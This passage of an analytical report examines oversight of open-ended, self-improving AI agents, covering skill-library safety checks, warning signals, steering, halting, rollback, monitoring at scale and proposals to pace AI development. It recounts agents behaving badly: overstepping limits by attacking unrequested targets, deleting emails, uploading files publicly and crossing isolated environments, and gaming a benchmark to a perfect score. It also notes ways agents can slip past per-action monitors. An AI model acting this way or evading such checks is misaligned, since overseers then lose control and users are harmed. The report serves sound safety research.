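| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 22.5% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 18.8% | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve prevented about four-fifths of the harm, but almost a fifth of new skills were still unsafe, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Each rate of harm comes from 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's lead over SecureClaw is one task. The version that judged skills only by their usefulness also prevented most of the harm, and its agents completed the most tasks. Removing unhelpful skills may therefore prevent much of the harm, even if nobody recognises the dangerous ones. A variant of SafeEvolve that tests whether a repaired skill is still useful recovered most of the lost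 performance, with harm at 5.3 percent.

An unsafe entry can outlast the conditions that produced it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with *Hyperagents*. Some tasks involved websites that certified their own identity, so the agent added a permanent instruction to skip the usual identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after evolving further on tasks without such websites.

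Checking only new entries would miss problems like this in the old ones. *Skill-V* (2026) notes that self-evolving libraries usually add a skill after a failure but rarely re-examine the skills they already have. Its method treats each stored skill as a claim that later experience can disprove. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) more simply blocks any update that would expose passwords or destroy material the agent is supposed to keep. It adds that this doesn't replace human review before anyone uses a skill outside a test environment.

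### Harmless entries that lead to dangerous ones

All these checks look for skills that are already unsafe, so they would pass a harmless skill that is a stepping stone to a dangerous one. The early ancestors of Picbreeder's Eye didn't look like an eye, and version 24 of the Darwin Gödel Machine just had a better way to replace text. If one of its descendants had learned to break into computers, someone who went back and read version 24 would still have found nothing alarming.

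In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then used the agents' self-improvement procedures to produce graders for Olympiad mathematics, a subject the agents had never worked on. The starting agent's procedure typically made no progress in 50 attempts, but the evolved procedures made a lot. A reviewer who classified the archive by subject would have had no reason to connect it with mathematics.

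Skills can also be dangerous in combination. A library of 1,000 skills contains

$$\binom{1000}{2}=499{,}500\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{1000}{3}=166{,}167{,}000\ \text{triples}$$

A person who spent a minute on each of the 1,000 entries could read them all in about 17 hours. At the same rate, the pairs would take about four working years and the triples almost 1,400. The next skill the agent adds creates another 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

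A language model could do this much faster. If it needs 2,000 tokens per combination and a million tokens cost $1 (both invented figures), it can check all the pairs for about $1,000 and all the triples for about $330,000. But it would have to recognise the dangerous combinations. Even if it wrongly flagged only one pair in 1,000, people would have about 500 false alarms to investigate.

Most combinations of skills are useless, and a supervisor can skip many of them by labelling skills according to their effects. Nine of the 25 episodes in Mao and colleagues' study involve a chain that collects data, processes it and sends it elsewhere. If 50 skills in the library read private files and 40 send data over the internet, only 2,000 pairs include one of each. Labelling works only for combinations that someone already knows to be dangerous. An agent can also combine skills during a task without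 saving the result, which leaves no record of the combination in the library.

### Signals that don't require recognising the danger

A supervisor who can't tell where an entry will lead can still look for unusual patterns in the record. Mao and colleagues tested one such pattern, the link between reusing a skill and later harm. When they stopped SafeEvolve from tracking this link, harm on ordinary tasks during the learning phase rose from 4.4 to 8.2 percent, but harm in the new session stayed at 4.0 percent. Tracking the link therefore has some value, but it gives a signal only after something has gone wrong.

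Their experiment doesn't test growth rate, frequent reuse by itself, sudden jumps in performance or new kinds of tool use as warning signs. The Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenClaw are relevant to these signals, but they are single cases seen in hindsight, so they can't show how often these signals would give a correct warning.

Growth rate is the easiest signal to measure and probably the least useful to a supervisor. A library can grow quickly because an agent is saving trivial variations, and one dangerous entry hardly changes the total.

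Version 24 of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have stood out for its heavy reuse, but only after other versions had built on it. Tracking reuse is more useful for deciding what to review first, because a flaw in a widely used skill can affect many other skills.

A sudden jump in performance deserves a closer look. The cheating agent reached a perfect score after two changes, which was a good reason to read those changes. But a supervisor who looked only at jumps would have missed some ancestors of the best coding agent, because they scored lower than their parents.

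New kinds of tool use seem to be more promising warning signs, because the supervisor can watch what an agent does without judging where a skill will lead. In the reported OpenClaw incident, an alarm for an agent's first scheduled job, or its first change to its own instructions, would have gone off two weeks before anyone noticed. The same alarm would not have gone off for version 24, because it edited files just as its ancestors had.

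Any of these signals would also produce false alarms. Suppose five of 1,000 entries are stepping stones to something dangerous, and a signal flags four of them along with 5 percent of the harmless entries. The supervisor has about 54 entries to examine instead of 1,000, but about 50 are false alarms. Reading them more closely may not reveal which four are the stepping stones.

Forking the run at the flagged entries might reveal more. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's ability to improve other agents by having it produce up to 50 new ones and comparing the best of them with the starting agent. A supervisor could do the same with each flagged entry and test its descendants for dangerous skills, using some tests invented by another model. For 54 entries, this means testing up to 2,700 agents. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 80 versions in two weeks, producing 50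 agents from every entry would take about nine days even if all 54 forks ran in parallel, and the original run would have to pause during that time.

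## Can an open-ended system be steered or halted once it is running?

A supervisor who finds something worrying in an agent's archive can try to redirect the run or end it. Redirecting it is harder than in ordinary training because the supervisor sets the conditions of the search and only indirectly influences what it produces.

### From the designer's wishes to the agent's goals

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of objectives. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not harming anyone. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn for themselves, the agent incentives are the goals those agents pursue.

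In a directed search, the explicit incentives are usually close to the ideal objective, but they can still differ. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives start further from the ideal objective. The agents' own goals can also differ from the explicit incentives. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but humans have other incentives, such as hunger. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

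A supervisor who wants the agents to behave differently has to change the explicit incentives and hope that the agents change as a result. A penalty for attacking other computers might produce agents that don't attack them, or agents that attack only where the penalty program can't detect it.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that a gap between the search's incentives and the agents' goals can be desirable, although most alignment research tries to close it. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans don't devote all their efforts to reproduction. But humans are a single case, judged by human standards, so this gives little reason to expect other agents to depart from their incentives in a direction we like.

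Indirect control has worked in some cases and failed in others. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, and people turned wolves into dogs. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

One difference is how long people stayed in control. Fox breeders could choose the parents in every generation and correct their mistakes. The people who released the toads made one decision, and after that the toads bred in an ecosystem that nobody controlled. An isolated AI system whose operator approves every parent is more like the fox farm, while an agent that posts its skills to a public registry is more like the toads. But the foxes show that people can reshape an animal that has already evolved by selecting for tameness, a single trait they can observe.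 That is easier than steering a process that keeps producing new things.

Choosing every parent by hand is also too slow for most AI systems. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to make most of the choices. They cite an experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, but nobody has shown that such choices also make it safer. The judge's own preferences can also dominate the archive, as with the soda cans in the AI version of Picbreeder.

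They also propose testing steering directly. A controller program would receive a complete description of the desired result and learn to set the incentives in a simple artificial world so that its agents produce that result. In reality nobody can describe the ideal objective completely, so the controller's failure even with this advantage would be strong evidence that the system is hard to steer.

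In Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected open-ended search to need much the same safety work as ordinary reinforcement learning, with the main difference being difficulty. This is plausible for the gaps between the three levels, since a robot trained with rewards can also learn the wrong goal. But difficulty matters a great deal in practice when a supervisor has to correct a new generation every few minutes.

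The researchers who defined open-endedness in terms of an observer argue that human supervisors must also understand new artifacts at least partly to give informed guidance. They suggest favouring systems designed to explain themselves or even to teach their observers. A system should also alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts, because nobody can ask about an artifact they don't know exists. The researchers consider it an open problem to direct such a system toward any objective without making it less open-ended.

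### The steps of a halt

If steering fails, the supervisor can halt the run, which takes four steps. Someone has to notice the problem, someone with the authority has to decide to stop, the process has to stop, and then someone has to undo whatever it has already spread. The system keeps working during the first three steps. If it makes $v$ attempts an hour, then after the dangerous attempt it makes another

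$$v\,(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}})$$

attempts before it stops. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an agent makes ten attempts an hour, and that its operator takes 24 hours to notice a problem, five hours to decide and six minutes to shut the agent down. The agent makes 291 more attempts. An instant off switch would prevent only one of them, while noticing the problem in 12 hours would prevent 120.

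In the OpenClaw email incident, by contrast, the third step failed, because the user couldn't halt the agent remotely while it was deleting emails. Sheth and colleagues relied on someone else's report of the incident and don't say whether the user recovered the emails.

The agent had lost the rule to ask first, which existed only as text in its working memory, and nothing in their account suggests that it resisted. A mail program that required the user's confirmation before deleting anything would have enforced the rule regardless of what the agent remembered. An off switch is also more reliable if it directly cuts off the agent's access to the account or computer instead of relying on the agent to obey a message.

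Halting a group of agents is harder than halting one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, so stopping one would not have stopped the others. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could build a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The swarm's operator couldn't stop such a network by switching off its own machines.

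Even a successful stop leaves things behind:

| What remains | What can undo it |
|---|---|
| An archive or skill library | Removing the bad entry and everything built on it |
| A trained network | Restoring parameters saved before the problem |
| Deleted or altered files | Backups, if there are any |
| Skills that other people have copied | Warning those people, who may not respond |
| Published results | Nothing reliable |

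Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. They included uploading files to the public internet and communicating between environments meant to be isolated. Switching off a model doesn't retrieve a file that strangers may have downloaded. If the model has sent messages to another environment, the supervisor has to check that environment too.

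For the archive itself, a supervisor can use rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier saved state. How much work this destroys depends on when the problem began. If each new version picks its parent at random from all the earlier ones, a flaw that first appears in version $k$ affects on average

$$\frac{n}{k}$$

of the $n$ versions in the archive, including version $k$ itself. In an archive of 1,000 versions, a flaw from version 100 affects ten on average, and one from version 4 affects 250. Real archives favour successful parents, so a flaw that came with a useful skill would spread further.

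A rollback may also not go back far enough. Lenski's bacteria soon grew on citrate again after a restart, because the frozen sample already contained some citrate users. An earlier sample with no citrate users might still have contained the mutations that made the ability more likely. An AI system that loses a dangerous skill but keeps the stepping stones that led to it may soon find the skill again, unless the supervisor also changes the conditions of the search.

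With step-by-step approval, the agent must get permission before each action, so there is less to undo. This is practical for one person's inbox, but not for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. A less demanding version requires approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting, sending or publishing. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest limiting what open-ended systems can do in the real world while oversight methods mature. Such limits don't protect against someone who copies the system and removes the limits.

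### Monitoring 30,000 agents

Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how it monitors its own agents. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Automatic monitors screened every action before it took effect. They blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Infobae adds that another monitor, working offline, flags one or two records in every thousand for further analysis.

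People couldn't check a billion decisions a month themselves. That is about 370 a second, so if each took ten seconds to check, Anthropic would need about 3,700 people reviewing at all hours. Sheth and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for open-ended systems, in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive reviewers.

The figures are good evidence that Anthropic can stop a single action before it takes effect, but they don't show how many harmful actions got through. Suppose half of the 21,000 blocks were justified. The monitors would then have missed about 100 harmful actions if they catch 99 percent of them, but about 10,500 if they catch only half. Anthropic would have reported the same number of blocks in either case. Its staff could estimate the share caught by planting known harmful actions and counting how many the monitors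 catch.

Monitors that judge one action at a time could also completely miss a harmful line of research, because it might contain no single action that they should block. An agent could find a method for making a dangerous chemical through ordinary steps such as reading papers, running simulations and comparing the results. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the related risk that AI will go from collaborating with people to making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

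Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company proposes to measure oversight by how much agent activity it monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags something. These measures cover noticing a problem much better than they cover the later steps of a halt. A company could test those steps with a drill in which it declares a harmless project dangerous and times how long it takes to stop every agent involved and find every copy of the results.

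Outsiders will also need to check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that the evaluators will monitor measures like these.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues call the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety structural, because they think it follows from open-ended exploration itself. Speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

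They illustrate this claim but don't prove it. A limited version does follow if safety depends on review. Suppose reviewing an artifact takes $a\,m$ hours, where $m$ is its novelty and $a$ is a constant, and the reviewers can supply $R$ hours of work per hour. If the system produces $v$ artifacts an hour, the share $q$ that they can review satisfies

$$q\,v\,m\le\frac{R}{a}$$

Ten reviewers who need half an hour per artifact can keep up with a system that produces 20 artifacts an hour. If the system doubles its speed, or if its artifacts become so novel that each takes twice as long to review, the reviewers can check only half of them. Doubling the number of reviewers, or giving them tools that halve the review time, would make it possible to check everything again. The trade-off between oversight and the system's speed or novelty therefore holds for a fixed reviewing capacity, but developers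 can relax it by spending more on review.

A poorly designed system may also have room to improve in both safety and performance. In Mao and colleagues' study of skill libraries, controls based only on skills' usefulness reduced harm and increased the number of tasks the agent completed. This suggests that safety and performance don't always conflict, but it doesn't refute Sheth and colleagues, because the number of completed tasks doesn't measure speed or novelty.

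Their practical advice is more modest than their claim. They want developers to choose the balance between the three goals openly and according to the stakes, with freer exploration in art and games and slower exploration in areas such as drug discovery. This advice is sensible even if the goals conflict only some of the time.

### Acting before or after the danger is clear

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so established that changing it is slow and expensive. The problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

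A single run of an open-ended system can pass through both stages of Collingridge's dilemma. Before the first attempt, its operator can change anything but has no results to learn from. After 10,000 attempts, the archive contains plenty of evidence, but other people may already have copied the skills. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later. Backups, saved states and approval for irreversible actions follow this advice by keeping the system easy to control for longer.

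Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before deployment. This puts the effort at the stage when control is easiest, but research on early systems may miss the dangers of later ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow down the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these risks directly. In Collingridge's terms, Amodei thinks that researchers now know enough to make use of extra time, and that control is still possible.

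His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. For comparison, Soni reports that safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The figure is conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

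In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. In June, according to The Decoder, the company had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

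Critics attack the plan from both sides. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newsletter thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standards Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". ETV Bharat points out that Amodei made his call during METR's assessment, which found that Anthropic itself was speeding up. This suggests that one company's good intentions won't be enough to carry out the plan, though it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

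Slowing the leading companies would also do little to stop a small group from running an open-ended agent on an existing model. The group might find dangerous skills, so defenders need ways to find them too. Supporters of open-ended search argue that it can help defenders by continually inventing new attacks, which can expose weaknesses that a fixed set of tests would miss. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but say the same search can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The benefit depends on defenders fixing the weaknesses before attackers find them. The archive of successful attacks is also dangerous and needs protection.

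Another approach is to make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. The researchers who defined open-endedness in terms of an observer think that some safety problems may be impossible to predict but solvable once they appear, so they recommend watching for new risks and coordinating responses quickly. Resilience suits open-ended systems because it doesn't require predicting which skills they will develop. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from many kinds of cyberattack, including some that nobody has invented yet.

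Resilience works best when harm arrives slowly or people can repair it. It may work less well against the botnet Amodei fears, which might spread before anyone had time to respond. Resilience also requires some foresight about broad types of harm, because a hospital prepared for data loss may still have too few beds and masks for an outbreak of a new disease.
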